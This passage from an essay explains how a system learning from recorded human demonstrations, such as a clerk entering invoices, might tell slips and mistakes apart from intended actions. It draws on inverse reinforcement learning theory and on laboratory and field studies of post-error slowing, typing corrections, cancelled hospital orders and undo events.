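The three ways of learning from a recording use different parts of the chain. Imitation learning needs the right action for each situation, and inverse reinforcement learning needs the goal. Programming by demonstration needs a complete procedure with the right constants and variables.

| Error | Imitation learner | Goal-inferring learner | Program recorder |
|---|---|---|---|
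| Slip: 1,520 typed for 1,250 | Drop the wrong entry or replace it with her correction | Give the entry almost no weight as evidence of a goal | Drop the wrong entry and any undo, and take the amount from the invoice |
| Lapse: no scan attached | Drop the example of submitting without a scan, and keep the steps before it | Do not lower the value of having a scan | Add the step from another recording, or ask |
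| Rule-based mistake: "Facilities" | Keep the other steps and replace the category | Keep the goal of filing correctly, and treat the old rule as her belief | Keep the step of choosing a category, and replace the rule that picks it |
| Knowledge-based mistake: total with tax | Keep the other steps and replace the figure | Keep the goal, note the false belief, and work out the figure again | Keep the step of filling in the field, and repair the calculation |

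Once the learner knows an action was an error, it can easily discard it, but it needs more information to work out the right action. After a slip, the demonstrator often provides that information by correcting herself a moment later. After a mistake, she usually doesn't. If a goal-inferring learner can find out the current rules, it can replace her mistaken belief with the correct one and work out which action would have served her goal. An imitation learner has no inferred goal to work from, so someone has to give it the right action.

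A learner still needs to make these decisions even if it predicts behaviour better. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, points out that a perfectly accurate model of a person lets a learner copy that person perfectly but not outperform them. A perfect model of the clerk would predict "Facilities" for every cleaning bill. To do better than her, a learner needs a model of her errors, which determines which parts of her behaviour to keep and which to discard. Christiano therefore calls the error model "the main affair".

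He accepts that a simple error model can be good enough in a narrow domain where people behave more or less rationally, such as driving, but doubts that it would be enough for designing a city or running a company. Entering invoices is about as narrow as office work gets, so a simple model would probably be adequate for the clerk's typing, but it would not explain what the clerk did in January.

### What an undo changes

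Suppose the clerk files an invoice in a folder called Archive, and the learner has to infer whether she meant to. The numbers here are invented. Before she acts, the learner assigns a probability of 0.2 to her intending to put this invoice in Archive. The invoice ends up there with probability 0.95 if she intends it and 0.05 if she intends something else. She undoes 5% of the actions she intended and 60% of her slips.

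The learner keeps one weight for "intended" and another for "not intended". After each new observation, it multiplies each weight by the probability of that observation if that hypothesis is true. The probability that the demonstrator intended the action is the "intended" weight divided by the sum of the two.

| What the learner has seen | Weight for "intended" | Weight for "not intended" | Probability that she intended it |
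|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.20 |
| She files the invoice under Archive | 0.2 × 0.95 = 0.19 | 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.04 | 0.83 |
| She then undoes it | 0.19 × 0.05 = 0.0095 | 0.04 × 0.60 = 0.024 | 0.28 |
| She leaves it there instead | 0.19 × 0.95 = 0.1805 | 0.04 × 0.40 = 0.016 | 0.92 |

The undo has such a large effect because it is 12 times as likely after a slip as after an intended action. Leaving the invoice alone has a smaller effect because people also leave many of their slips alone. Even after an undo, the chance that she meant what she did is more than one in four, so a program that deletes every undone action would sometimes delete a real decision that she later changed.

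The result depends heavily on the invented rates. If she undid only 20% of her slips, the learner should still think after an undo that she probably meant to use Archive, though only with a probability of 0.54. With the other numbers fixed, an undo makes a slip the more likely explanation only if she undoes more than about 24% of her slips. Realistic rates have to come from studies that compare undone actions with what people meant.

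The learner also cannot tell from the undo which folder she wanted. The remaining probability of 0.72 covers every other intention she might have had, and her next choice of folder is the best evidence of which one she had.

How far someone gets before turning back can also help distinguish a mistaken action from a mistaken plan. Alanqary and colleagues suggest that if a person takes one step out of the house, then turns back for their keys, an observer may well infer a mistaken action. If the person walks all the way to the bus stop first, a mistaken plan seems more likely. In the clerk's case, an undo right after the click fits a slip better than one after she has filed ten invoices in the same folder.

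If she never undoes the action, 0.92 is the probability that she meant to use Archive, not that Archive was the right place. Suppose a fifth of her intended filings there follow an outdated rule, and she undoes those no more often than the others. Then a fifth of the intended filings she leaves in place will also be wrong, so the lack of an undo does not rule out a mistake.

### Why behaviour alone cannot separate goals from errors

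All these calculations depend on assumptions about how the clerk's mind works, such as how often her actions depart from her intentions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that a learner could not work out both those assumptions and her goals from recordings, however many it had.

Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person with two unknowns. The reward function, *R*, represents what the person wants by giving a score to each action in each situation. The planner, *p*, is whatever turns those wants into behaviour, including all the person's biases and errors. It covers the beliefs, intentions and slips in the chain above. Applying the planner to the reward function gives the person's policy, π, which is what they would do in every possible situation, so *p*(*R*) = π. To make the learner's task as easy as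 possible, Armstrong and Mindermann assume that it already knows the whole policy.

Any reward function fits the observed policy, because it can be paired with a planner that ignores it and always produces that policy. The clerk's behaviour is therefore compatible with wanting accurate records, wanting disordered accounts or wanting nothing.

The other ambiguities in inverse reinforcement learning are milder. Doubling every score in a reward function does not change what the person prefers. If the person always acts optimally, watching them in enough different environments can settle most other doubts. More environments do not necessarily help when the person's rationality is itself in question. The possible loss is also large. Armstrong and Mindermann measure it as regret, the value a policy loses compared with the best one available. They apply an earlier theorem showing that, for any policy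 the learner might adopt, some reward function gives that policy at least half of the worst possible regret. The observed behaviour cannot rule out that reward function.

Scientists face a similar problem all the time, because infinitely many theories fit any set of data, and they usually respond by preferring simple ones. Armstrong and Mindermann test that response, measuring an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. They find three absurd explanations that are about as short as any can be. In the first, the person wants nothing and just follows the policy. In the second, the person always takes the action with the highest immediate reward, and the reward is 1 for whatever they actually do and 0 for everything else. Under this explanation, the clerk wanted to type 1,520. The third reverses the sign of every reward and has the person always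 choose the lowest, which means they dislike everything they do.

All three absurd explanations are short because each consists of the policy and a few extra instructions. No explanation can be much shorter than the policy itself, since it must contain enough information to generate that policy.

The true explanation can also be turned into a false one that is only a few symbols longer. If the person's reward function is reversed, and the planner is changed to treat each reward function as the original planner would have treated its opposite, the two reversals cancel out and the behaviour stays the same. A preference for simplicity is therefore not enough to distinguish a clerk who wants correct records and usually succeeds from one who wants incorrect records and is so perverse that she usually fails.

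These results hold for any programming language in which the necessary operations are short, as they are in ordinary languages, though one could contrive a language in which they fail. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, but do not prove, that the explanation a sensible person would accept is more complex than the absurd ones. They note that a full account of human bias needs a lot of detail, such as why an irrelevant number shifts what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. People also disagree about what is rational, both across cultures and within them, and nobody has found a simple way to separate wants from biases.

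This last part is less convincing. It shows that the sensible explanation is complex, but the policy is complex too. If a person's real goals and limitations produce the behaviour, the shortest program for the behaviour might well include them, and the sensible explanation would then be only slightly longer than that program. Even so, the reversed explanation would be almost exactly as short as the sensible one, so simplicity would still not be enough to choose between them.

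### How far error psychology fills the gap

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a learner needs normative assumptions, their term for assumptions about what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. They hope that a small set of these, with enough data, will let the learner infer the rest.

Error psychology looks like a good source of assumptions for interpreting demonstrations. It gives the learner reason to assume that people usually do what they intend in routine tasks, that their slips tend to resemble the intended action or a habit, that interruptions make them lose steps, and that when they reverse an action at once, they are usually moving towards what they meant. Together these assumptions rule out absurd interpretations of what a clerk wants. If she types 1,520 and immediately changes it to 1,250, the learner can treat the first number as an error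 and need not suppose that she wanted both in turn.

But without the assumption, the learner cannot use the undo to rule out the perverse clerk. The undo is also behaviour, and so part of the clerk's policy, and the perverse clerk would press the same keys. Likewise, asking the clerk where cleaning bills go is useful only if the learner assumes that she understands the question and answers sincerely.

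The psychologists needed such assumptions too. Norman had to trust people's accounts of what they had intended, and Allwood and Montgomery assumed that their participants were trying to get the answers right. Error psychology starts from assumptions that almost everyone shares, rather than extracting intentions from raw behaviour, and adds detail about when and how often things go wrong. Armstrong and Mindermann similarly note that in ordinary life people often agree about who is being irrational, and infer that people must share assumptions that go beyond simplicity. Borrowing those assumptions seems reasonable for a learner that enters invoices, since hardly anyone would dispute that the clerk wants the books to be right.

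A learner can also look beyond behaviour to the process that produces it. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a strong hand that only an unlikely pair of cards could beat, but Bob has been playing confidently. She calls his bet. She may want the money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win, or she may want to please Bob by losing and have judged from his confidence that he will win. These goals are opposites in this hand, yet both lead her to call. If Alice were a computer program, one could check whether it estimated her chances from the cards or from Bob's manner. This check works only if the parts of the program represent what their names suggest, and the parts of a human brain are not labelled.

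Pauses, false starts and corrections give a learner limited evidence of how a person reached an action. Experiments that control what people are trying to do can show which of these signs go with which process.

Such traces will help most with slips, and much less with a choice that someone makes smoothly and deliberately every time. The clerk clearly intended to put the 15 cleaning bills under "Facilities", and error psychology gives good reasons for thinking so, but it cannot show whether she is following an old rule or ignoring a new one. The distinction between slips and mistakes also doesn't cover every way people fall short of what they want. In an example from Steinhardt and Evans, someone puts off writing a paper until the last possible day even though she cares about it. She has not slipped, and she need not believe anything false.

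Comparing several demonstrators may not help either. Reason describes error traps, situations that keep producing the same kind of error in different people. If the label "taxable amount" misleads most clerks, most of their recordings will contain the same error.

Later theoretical work addresses the narrower question of how wrong the learner's assumptions can be before they do harm. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives exact conditions for how far a demonstrator can depart from each of the standard models of human choice before the learner infers the wrong reward function. A designer could use conditions like these to judge whether a few typing errors matter. To apply them to the cleaning bills, the designer would still need to know what the clerk was trying to do. A log showing that she never opened the January email would be better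 evidence of that than another hundred bills under "Facilities".

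## Laboratory studies of hesitation, slowing and correction around an error

Most recordings include times, though few include a log of the emails someone has opened. The software that records the clerk can timestamp every keystroke and click, so a learner could check whether she paused before choosing "Facilities" or slowed down after typing 1,520. Psychologists have measured such changes in timing since the 1960s, mostly by having people press one of a few keys as fast as they can, hundreds of times. The tasks are artificial, but the experimenter decides in advance which response is right, so nobody has to work out afterwards whether a response was an error.

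### Measuring the slowing after an error

People usually take longer to respond when their previous response was wrong, an effect that psychologists call post-error slowing. Pfister and Foerster (2021), in *How to measure post-error slowing*, compare two ways of calculating it. The traditional measure is

slowing = (mean time of correct responses after an error) − (mean time of correct responses after a correct response).

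This formula can mislead if a person's speed and accuracy drift together during a session. Someone who gets tired may become slower and make more errors towards the end, and the slowness will then look like an effect of the errors. A more recent method compares response times just before and just after each error, when the person was presumably about equally tired.

But people often speed up just before an error, and the newer measure adds this speeding to the slowing that follows. Pfister and Foerster reanalysed two large datasets to see how much difference this makes. In one, people judged whether strings of letters were real words. In the other, they did a flanker task, which involves responding to a target while trying to ignore distracting symbols beside it.

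| Task | Speeding before an error | Slowing, traditional measure | Slowing, newer measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word or non-word | 4.6 ms | 24.6 ms | 29.3 ms |
| Flanker | 11.7 ms | 25.5 ms | 37.2 ms |

In the flanker task, almost a third of the slowing in the last column comes from faster responses before the error. A run of quick responses tends to end in a slower one even without an error. In runs of correct flanker responses, the response after two successive speed-ups was slower about 70% of the time. A slow response after a fast one therefore doesn't show that anything went wrong.

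Pfister and Foerster advise researchers to look at several responses on each side of an error. If speed and accuracy drift together, they suggest comparing more distant responses, such as the fourth before the error and the fourth after it. That requires long runs of correct responses around many errors, which a recording of one invoice can't supply.

### Why people slow down

Whether a learner should trust the actions that follow an error depends on why people slow down after making one. Adkins, Zhang and Lee (2024) describe several competing explanations in *People are more error-prone after committing an error*.

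The best-known explanation for slowing after an error is that people become more cautious. Many models of simple decisions assume that a person gathers evidence until there is enough to justify a response. After an error, the person may require more evidence, and so respond later but more accurately. If so, the clerk's work would be most reliable just after an error.

In another account, an error is a rare and surprising event. It draws people's attention, much as a sudden noise might, and this orienting response distracts them from whatever comes next. In the psychologist Jan Wessel's version, the surprise briefly inhibits movement and thought before the person adjusts to the particular error. Accuracy should therefore drop at first and recover quickly.

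An error may also impair the processing behind the next decision, for instance by weakening the evidence the person takes in. People would then be slower and less accurate, with no benefit from the extra time.

Accuracy should help separate these accounts, and in many experiments it stays the same or falls after an error, especially when the next item appears quickly. But the results are hard to interpret if people choose when to respond, because someone whose processing is worse than usual may wait longer to compensate and be just as accurate as before.

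### When people cannot slow down

Adkins and colleagues therefore took away the choice of when to respond. In each trial a bar filled up over two seconds, and the participant had to press a key at the moment it was full. At a random point in those two seconds, one of four symbols or colours appeared and determined which of four keys was correct, so the participant had anywhere from almost no time to nearly two seconds to prepare. About 45 people took part in each of four online experiments, with somewhat fewer in the second, and each person did 400 trials.

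The researchers fitted a simple model to the results. If *t* is the time a person has had to prepare, then

P(correct) = α × (1 − *F*(*t*)) + β × *F*(*t*).

*F*(*t*) is the probability that the person has prepared the right response by time *t*, α is the chance of guessing correctly without having prepared it, and β is the chance of producing the right response once it should be ready. If an error made people think more slowly, *F*(*t*) would rise later, but the effect would disappear on trials with plenty of time. If an error made them more prone to slips, β would fall, and extra time would not help.

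The chance of producing a prepared response (β) fell after errors in all four experiments. When the next trial began immediately, it was 96% after a correct response and 91% after an error, so the chance of a slip roughly doubled. With a two-second gap between trials, the drop was smaller, from 97% to 95%. People were less accurate after errors even when they had more than a second to prepare. There was little sign that they prepared more slowly, apart from a possible delay of about 30 ms in the fourth experiment.

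These results count against caution as the whole explanation. If it were, people with as much time as they needed should have been at least as accurate after an error as otherwise. A brief distraction doesn't explain the results very well either, although the smaller effect after a longer gap suggests that something fades. Adkins and colleagues propose that people normally slow down to compensate for impaired processing. They concede that the slowing and the extra slips could be separate effects of the same error.

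Adkins and colleagues looked at slips that people made after more than a second of preparation. In these slips, people were more likely to press the same key as on the previous trial if that trial had also been an error. The regression coefficients imply that the odds of a repeat were about 2.4 to 5.6 times as high after an error, depending on the experiment.

A repeated wrong action therefore need not be intended. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the clerk clicks a particular wrong category 95% of the time if she intends it and 2% of the time if she doesn't. If slips were independent, two such clicks in a row would favour the view that she intended both by about 2,256 to 1. If one slip raises the chance of the same slip on the next invoice to 10%, the ratio drops to about 451 to 1. Two clicks are still better evidence than one, but a learner that treats the second as independent will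 be overconfident that she intended them.

This effect explains little about the 15 cleaning bills. In most of the experiments, one correct response in between removed nearly all of the effect, and the clerk files many other invoices correctly between cleaning bills. An old habit could still cause the same slip repeatedly, but that would be a different process.

Nobody asked the participants which key they had meant to press, so the word "slip" is partly an interpretation. Adkins and colleagues accept that people may sometimes have forgotten which key went with a symbol. Someone who had learned a wrong pairing would press the same wrong key whenever that symbol came up twice in a row, which would be a mistake rather than a slip. A spell of inattention lasting several trials could also produce a cluster of errors. The researchers think such inattention is unlikely, because people were no more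 likely to mistime their responses around a wrong key press. They also excluded between 31% and 40% of trials because people responded too early or too late, though including these trials made little difference.

### Slowing without noticing

If people slowed down only after errors they noticed, slowing could at least help a learner find the actions that a demonstrator would recognise as mistakes. Niessen, Wickert and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing the behavioural correlates of error awareness*, tested this with a task designed to produce many errors that people miss. Four targets, such as a blue ball and a green ice cream, stayed on the screen, each with its own button. Two more objects then appeared above them. If either object matched a target in both colour and kind, participants had to choose that target. If neither did, they had to choose the target whose colour and kind were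 both absent from the pair. After each response, they rated whether it was correct.

The 21 participants made errors on 18.3% of trials and noticed 69.1% of those errors. They took 1,476 ms on average to respond after an error and 1,446 ms after a correct response. They averaged 1,465 ms after errors they had noticed and 1,485 ms after errors they had missed, a difference that was not statistically significant.

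With so few participants, the study is weak evidence that awareness makes no difference. The published figures imply a 95% confidence interval from about 70 ms faster to 30 ms slower after noticed errors than after unnoticed ones. The overall slowing was only 30 ms, so the experiment could easily have missed a difference that large. Niessen and colleagues also warn that asking people to judge every response draws their attention to errors and may change what they do next. At best, the study gives a learner no reason to treat slowing as a sign that someone has noticed an error.

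In a second experiment with 20 people, about three quarters of the errors on trials that called for the matching rule came from using the other rule. Participants noticed only 36% of these errors. Applying a good rule in the wrong situation is one of Reason's rule-based mistakes, though some participants may have just overlooked the match under time pressure. People noticed far more of their rule-based mistakes in the database experiment by Rizzo, Bagnara and Visciola, where the search results could reveal a mistake. In the 20-person experiment, the computer highlighted the chosen target whether or not it was right.

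### Corrections at the keyboard

Typing is closer to what the clerk does, and pressing the backspace key is a more visible sign of error than slowing. Typing also provides clearer evidence that slowing and awareness of an error can each occur without the other.

Logan and Crump (2010), in *Cognitive Illusions of Authorship Reveal Hierarchical Error Detection in Skilled Typists*, secretly changed what skilled typists saw on the screen. Scientific American's *Fingers Know When You Type Wrong* describes the task as 600 five-letter words, shown one at a time. Sometimes the computer inserted an error into a correctly typed word, and sometimes it corrected an error the typist had made. Typists slowed down after the corrected errors but not after the inserted ones. However, they reported having made the inserted errors and claimed to have typed the corrected words correctly. According to National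 Geographic's *Two ways of spotting mistakes while typing*, about 20% of them noticed nothing unusual even when the researchers asked directly whether the computer had been correcting their words.

Logan and Crump conclude that typists check their work by monitoring both their movements and the text on the screen. Their slowing after errors depends on the first check, and their reports of errors depend on the second. Typists' own accounts partly support this. Rieger and Bart (2016), in *Typing Style and the Use of Different Sources of Information during Typing*, surveyed 293 people, who said they used the screen more than anything else to detect errors. Ten-finger typists reported relying more than others on touch and on a sense that something was about to go wrong. Rieger and Bart mention earlier evidence that skilled typists press a wrong key less hard than a right one, but an ordinary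 keyboard doesn't record force.

This matters for recordings made with software that autocorrects or completes words. If the clerk mistypes a supplier's name and the software fixes it, she may sincerely say that she typed it correctly. If the software inserts the wrong name, she may say the error was hers. A learner should keep the original keystrokes as well as the final text, and should not rely on asking her who made the error.

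Pinet and Nozari (2022), in *Correction Without Consciousness in Complex Tasks*, analysed a much larger set of typing errors, 14,841 made by 136 people in two online experiments. Participants heard a word of seven or eight letters and had 1,800 ms to type it. Afterwards they said whether they had made an error, and were told to include any they had corrected. They reported 69% of their errors in the first experiment and 68% in the second, but tried to correct only 29% and 37%.

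The deadline probably explains much of the gap. A typical participant pressed the first key about 0.33 seconds after the signal and each later key about 0.17 seconds after the last, so an eight-letter word took about 1.5 seconds. That left 0.3 seconds before the deadline, but pressing backspace and retyping a letter took nearly 0.6. The program went on recording for half a second after the deadline, but people had little reason to use that time. Pinet and Nozari also counted any word with too few keystrokes as an error, so some of the errors may be words that people had no time to finish.

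These correction rates are therefore a poor guide to how often the clerk would fix a wrong amount when working at her own pace. However, people in the first experiment corrected less than a third of the errors they went on to report, so people in a hurry may leave an error in place even when they know it is wrong. A learner should therefore give less weight to the lack of a correction when the demonstrator was rushed.

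In Pinet and Nozari's first typing experiment, people reported no error in 173 of the 900 responses where they had used backspace. In the second experiment, they asked people separately about errors and about attempts to correct them, and people reported no error in 394 of 3,817 such responses. When asked in those 394 cases whether they had tried to correct anything, people said no 61% of the time. Pinet and Nozari conclude that people can repair a typing error without being conscious of it. They argue that people had not simply forgotten the corrections, because forgetting should have been most common for corrections in the middle of a word, and it was not.

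However, the reports were unreliable in both directions. On 825 trials in the second experiment, people said they had tried to correct an error but had never pressed backspace. Careless answers could therefore also explain some of the unreported corrections. They probably don't explain all of them, because the average time before each keystroke was slightly shorter in unreported corrections than in reported ones.

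| Keystroke | Correction reported | Correction not reported |
|---|---|---|
| Letters before the error | 173 ms | 167 ms |
| Wrong letter | 238 ms | 227 ms |
| Backspace | 395 ms | 385 ms |
| Replacement letter | 182 ms | 164 ms |

Only the differences for the backspace and the replacement letter were statistically reliable, and they are much too small to show whether someone was aware of a particular correction. For most purposes the learner doesn't need this information, because a person who replaces a wrong letter without noticing has still produced the intended word, and the learner should copy the replacement.

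Office recordings give a better idea of how common corrections are in ordinary work. *AI-augmented ACT-R modeling in real interfaces* (Bagherzadeh and Tehranchi, 2026) reanalysed recordings of people following a 14-part procedure in Excel. In the keystroke logs of 19 people, 160 of 639 formula entries, or 25%, contained at least one backspace. An entry was about ten characters long, and people began a correction about once every 30 characters. The share of entries with a correction did not differ significantly between parts of the procedure, though typing speed did.

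These figures exclude uncorrected errors, so they can't show what proportion of errors people fix. They also don't separate slips from other reasons for deleting text. Bagherzadeh and Tehranchi used the corrections to set how often a simulated user hits the wrong key, but a person who misreads a formula, types it as intended and then checks the instructions will also press backspace. If a program recorded these entries and replayed every keystroke, about one in four replays would include a deletion.

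### Pauses before an action

Slowing and backspacing come after an error, but a pause before an action is harder to interpret because there may have been no error.

In some tasks, people hesitate before they make an error. Pinet and Nozari's typists took 392 ms to begin a word they would mistype and 318 ms to begin one they would type correctly. In the task with the coloured targets, wrong responses took 1,672 ms and correct ones 1,399 ms. But Niessen and colleagues point out that errors in simple tasks are often faster than correct responses, because people act before they are ready. An error could therefore be a quick, premature click or a slow, uncertain one, and the learner has to know which kind of task it is watching to tell which is more likely.

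Many pauses have causes other than error, such as reading. In the Excel recordings, people averaged 0.83 seconds between keystrokes in one part of the procedure and 0.58 in another, and they typed more slowly where they had more to take in from the instructions. When Bagherzadeh and Tehranchi's simulated user had to look back at the instructions between pieces of a formula, its average interval rose from 0.37 to 0.89 seconds. Adding errors, checks and repairs left the interval almost unchanged. Real people averaged 0.70 seconds, so the simulation probably spends too much time looking back.

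People may also hesitate because the choice is hard. If people respond once they have gathered enough evidence, they will take longer when two options are nearly equal, even if they choose correctly. The clerk might pause over a bill that covers both cleaning and repairs, then pick the category that best fits the company's rules. A learner that discarded slow choices as doubtful would lose some of the most informative parts of the recording.

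People sometimes pause even though they have already decided what to do. Adkins and colleagues describe earlier experiments in which people were ready well before they responded, and others in which response times reflected habit more than the work the task required. The delay may also come from the computer, as when a web page is slow to load or a menta takes a moment to open. A screen recording can rule out some of these causes if it shows when the page became usable, but it usually can't show whether a clerk was reading an invoice, thinking about it or looking out of the window.

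None of these experiments tested whether an onlooker could infer someone's intention from a pause, but they suggest that the onlooker would at least need to see what was on the screen at the time. A pause over an open chat message raises the chance that the next step will be missing, as it did for Alexander's pilots. A pause at the label "taxable amount" suggests that the clerk is reasoning without a rule. That gives the onlooker a reason to check the figure, but the pause would look much the same if the clerk had worked it out correctly.

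### From averages to a single recording

Post-error slowing appears consistently in large data sets, but it is almost useless for deciding whether a particular action was an error. Suppose a person's response times follow a normal curve with a standard deviation of 100 ms, and an error adds 25 ms to the next response. A response 200 ms slower than average is then only 1.6 times as likely after an error as after a correct response. If 5% of responses are errors, one such delay raises the probability that the previous response was an error from 5% to about 8%. Averaging 100 responses makes the same 25 ms easy to detect, because the standard deviation of the average is only 10 ms.

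The extra delay before a wrong letter is larger, at about 60 ms, but people's normal typing speeds differ by more than that. In Pinet and Nozari's first experiment, the fastest typist averaged 107 ms per keystroke and the slowest 235 ms, about as long as people took on average over a wrong letter. A learner would have to compare the clerk's timing with her own usual pace on similar fields, using a recording long enough to establish that pace. Even then, an extra 60 ms would rarely stand out, because intervals of more than half a second are normal in spreadsheet work.

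A backspace is much more useful in a single recording because it is a separate event that the learner can see without averaging. About 60% of the corrections in Pinet and Nozari's data consisted of one backspace straight after the wrong letter. If the clerk types 15, deletes the 5 at once and types 2, a slip of the finger is a better explanation than a change of plan. If she deletes a whole amount after looking back at the invoice, she may have misread it, or she may have entered the figure she intended and then decided it was the wrong one to use.

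In the typing experiments, the researchers chose the words, so a deletion was nearly always an attempt to fix an error. The clerk decides what to enter, and she can delete something she intended a moment earlier. These experiments can't measure how often people do that when using real software.

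## Studies that check undone actions against what the person meant

Researchers need a log of the reversal and a separate account of what the person was trying to do to find out how often people reverse something they intended. Hospitals have collected both kinds of record for many cases. When a doctor orders a drug on a computer and cancels the order a few minutes later, the log records both actions, and a researcher can phone the doctor and ask what happened.

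### Cancelled orders in hospitals

In *Understanding and preventing wrong-patient electronic orders*, Adelman, Kalkut and colleagues (2013) wanted to count the orders that clinicians place for the wrong patient. Their retract-and-reorder measure counts cases in which the same clinician places an order for one patient, cancels it within 10 minutes, and places it again for a different patient within the next 10 minutes. In the version used in *Association of Display of Patient Photographs in the Electronic Health Record* (2020), the second order must also be identical to the first. The measure relies on the replacement order as well as the cancellation because the replacement suggests what the clinician had meant to do.

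Researchers checked the measure by phoning clinicians soon after the computer flagged an order. The review *Automated search methods for identifying wrong patient order entry* (Garrod, Fox and Rutter, 2023) reports that 76.2% of the flagged events were wrong-patient orders (95% confidence interval 70.6% to 81.9%). That interval implies roughly 220 interviews. Many of the false alarms came from specialist rounds, such as those for patients fed intravenously. In another study, researchers confirmed 66.7% of flagged events as wrong-patient orders.

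*A framework for developing, validating, and utilizing automated measures of order errors* (Spector, Grauer and colleagues, 2026) describes how Adelman's group now carries out these checks. A program searches the log every 30 minutes. A researcher phones the clinician within six hours of the event and asks open questions about what happened and why, without suggesting that it was an error. Two other clinicians independently read the answers and the order details and decide whether the event was the kind of error the measure is meant to find. A third settles any disagreement. Reviewers who are unsure must call the event a false alarm, so the share of events confirmed as errors is a conservative estimate. But the reviewers also see the log, so their judgement is not fully independent of it.

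A confirmed error in these studies can be a slip, a lapse or a mistake. Reviewers count an order as an error if the clinician placed it unintentionally, lacked knowledge or failed to follow a protocol. The group then sorts the errors with a scheme based on Reason's and Rasmussen's work, but Spector and colleagues don't report what proportion falls into each category.

The interviews changed the accepted explanation for wrong-patient orders. Interruptions accounted for 80.6% of the errors, while clicking the name next to the intended one accounted for only 10.6%. Focus groups and surveys had suggested that clinicians often misclicked in this way. A doctor who returns from an interruption and types an order into whichever record is open may be entering the order she intends, but for the wrong patient. That is closer to a mode error than to a slip of the hand. A learner could still copy the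 order, as long as it pairs the order with the patient she had in mind.

### What the replacement and the delay reveal

Wrong-patient orders make up a small part of what clinicians cancel. In 2018, clinicians in one large hospital system placed 21.4 million orders and cancelled 385,965 of them within 30 minutes. They placed only 3% of the cancelled orders again for another patient, and 29% again for the same patient with one detail changed, such as the dose. The other 68% include orders they replaced with a different drug or test, orders they placed in error and did not replace, and orders they cancelled for reasons other than error.

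Adelman (2022) set out to extend the method to wrong doses, drugs, routes and frequencies, aiming to confirm more than 75% of flagged events. Spector and colleagues give preliminary results for wrong frequency, where a clinician changes only how often the patient should receive a drug. They allowed 30 minutes for the cancellation and 10 for the new order, and confirmed 130 of 151 flagged events, or 86%. They report cumulative totals for several time limits, so subtracting each total from the next gives the results for separate periods.

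| Time from order to cancellation | Events checked | Confirmed as errors |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 5 minutes | 89 | 78 (88%) |
| 5 to 10 minutes | 27 | 20 (74%) |
| 10 to 15 minutes | 25 | 23 (92%) |
| 15 to 30 minutes | 10 | 9 (90%) |

The later groups are small, but there is no sign that a quick cancellation is more likely to indicate an error than one 20 minutes later. Longer delays may matter more. In an older study that Garrod and colleagues summarise, reviewers judged 66% of drug orders stopped within 45 minutes to be inappropriate, compared with 55% of those stopped within two hours. That study did not require a replacement order. When events are selected because a near-identical order replaced the first, a few minutes' difference in cancellation time seems to add little evidence about whether the first was an error.

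The false alarms show why people reverse sound decisions. Sometimes a laboratory result arrives after the order and changes what the patient needs. In other cases, both versions are appropriate and the clinician switches to one that the pharmacy has in stock or that is easier to give. The size of the change can help distinguish errors from these changes. Spector and colleagues suggest that changing an insulin dose from 3 units to 30 probably corrects an error, while changing it from 29 to 30 may only reflect what is available. For wrong doses, they also exclude replacing one 40 mg order with two of 20 mg, because the total stays the same.

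Some ordering systems let clinicians give a reason for cancelling, which may be an easier way to learn what they meant. In two studies that Garrod and colleagues review, 78% and 93% of the orders that clinicians had marked as errors were medication errors. But in an earlier study, when clinicians chose "wrong patient" as the reason, it was accurate only about 48% of the time. A menu of reasons in the clerk's software might therefore show that something went wrong without reliably identifying the kind of error.

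### Undo and erase in creative software

People who draw or edit pictures often try things out, so an undo in their work may not be a good sign of error. *Undo and Erase Events as Indicators of Usability Problems* (Akers, Simpson and colleagues, 2009) tested this in SketchUp, a 3D modeling program. *Backtracking Events as Indicators of Usability Problems in Creation-Oriented Applications* (Akers, Jeffries and colleagues, 2012) describes that experiment in more detail and adds two with the photo editor Photoshop. The researchers wanted to find usability problems, meaning places where the software gives people trouble.

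In a pilot study with 54 people, two SketchUp designers watched screen recordings of the moments around each reversal. They knew what each person had been asked to build, but in nearly half of these clips they thought something had probably gone wrong and could not tell what. The researchers then asked people to think aloud while working, or to comment alone on their clips afterwards, but the comments were too brief to help much. People explained themselves better when they watched the clips with another participant.

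The main SketchUp experiment used this method with 35 people, from complete beginners to experts. Each spent 15 minutes on a task such as making the legs of a bridge the same height. The software logged every undo and erase, and saved a clip of about 20 seconds around each one, merging clips that overlapped. Right after the task, people described what had led to each undo or erase, whether the software had surprised them and how they had got around any difficulty. In the first Photoshop experiment, 24 people retouched a photograph and then explained their undos in the same way.

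| | SketchUp undo | SketchUp erase | Photoshop undo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clips recorded | 139 | 113 | 130 |
| Clips clear enough to judge | 129 | 103 | 102 |
| Clips that showed a problem | 129 (100%) | 40 (39%) | 97 (95%) |

The difference between undo and erase comes from how people build models. They draw temporary lines to align objects and erase them afterward. They also erase extra edges that SketchUp draws automatically. Undo would not work for the temporary lines, because it would also undo the alignment.

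The figures for undo are probably too high. If none of the 28 Photoshop clips that the researchers discarded showed a problem, the share of clips showing one falls from 95% to 75%. Akers's 2010 dissertation, *Backtracking Events as Indicators of Software Usability Problems*, reports 12% false alarms for the same experiment, while the later article reports 4.9%. The researchers also counted a clip as showing a problem if it showed any difficulty, even one unrelated to the undo.

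A usability problem is also not the same as an error. One of the five Photoshop false alarms was a slip by someone who hurried on after the researchers had told everyone to stop. It counted as a false alarm because it revealed nothing wrong with the software, but it would still matter to a learner. People could also press a button to report difficulties as they worked. When the researchers asked SketchUp users why they had not reported a problem that a reversal revealed, 30 of the 52 explanations were that they blamed themselves, and those are the cases a learner most needs to find.

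Even when someone presses undo because of a real problem, the problem may not be in the step just before it. One person tried to move an object that was fixed in place, saw nothing happen, and pressed undo anyway to make sure nothing had changed. A learner that discards the last recorded step after each undo could discard a good one.

The method also missed problems. Reversals revealed 23 of the 25 severe problems in SketchUp and 14 of the 19 in Photoshop, but the totals of 25 and 19 include only problems that showed up in a reversal or were reported by someone. In the third experiment, another 24 people worked in Photoshop while thinking aloud beside a professional moderator. Of the 106 problems the researchers classified from the two Photoshop groups, thinking aloud revealed 74 and reversals 45. The group that thought aloud had 25 minutes for the task instead of 15, which may explain part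 of the gap.

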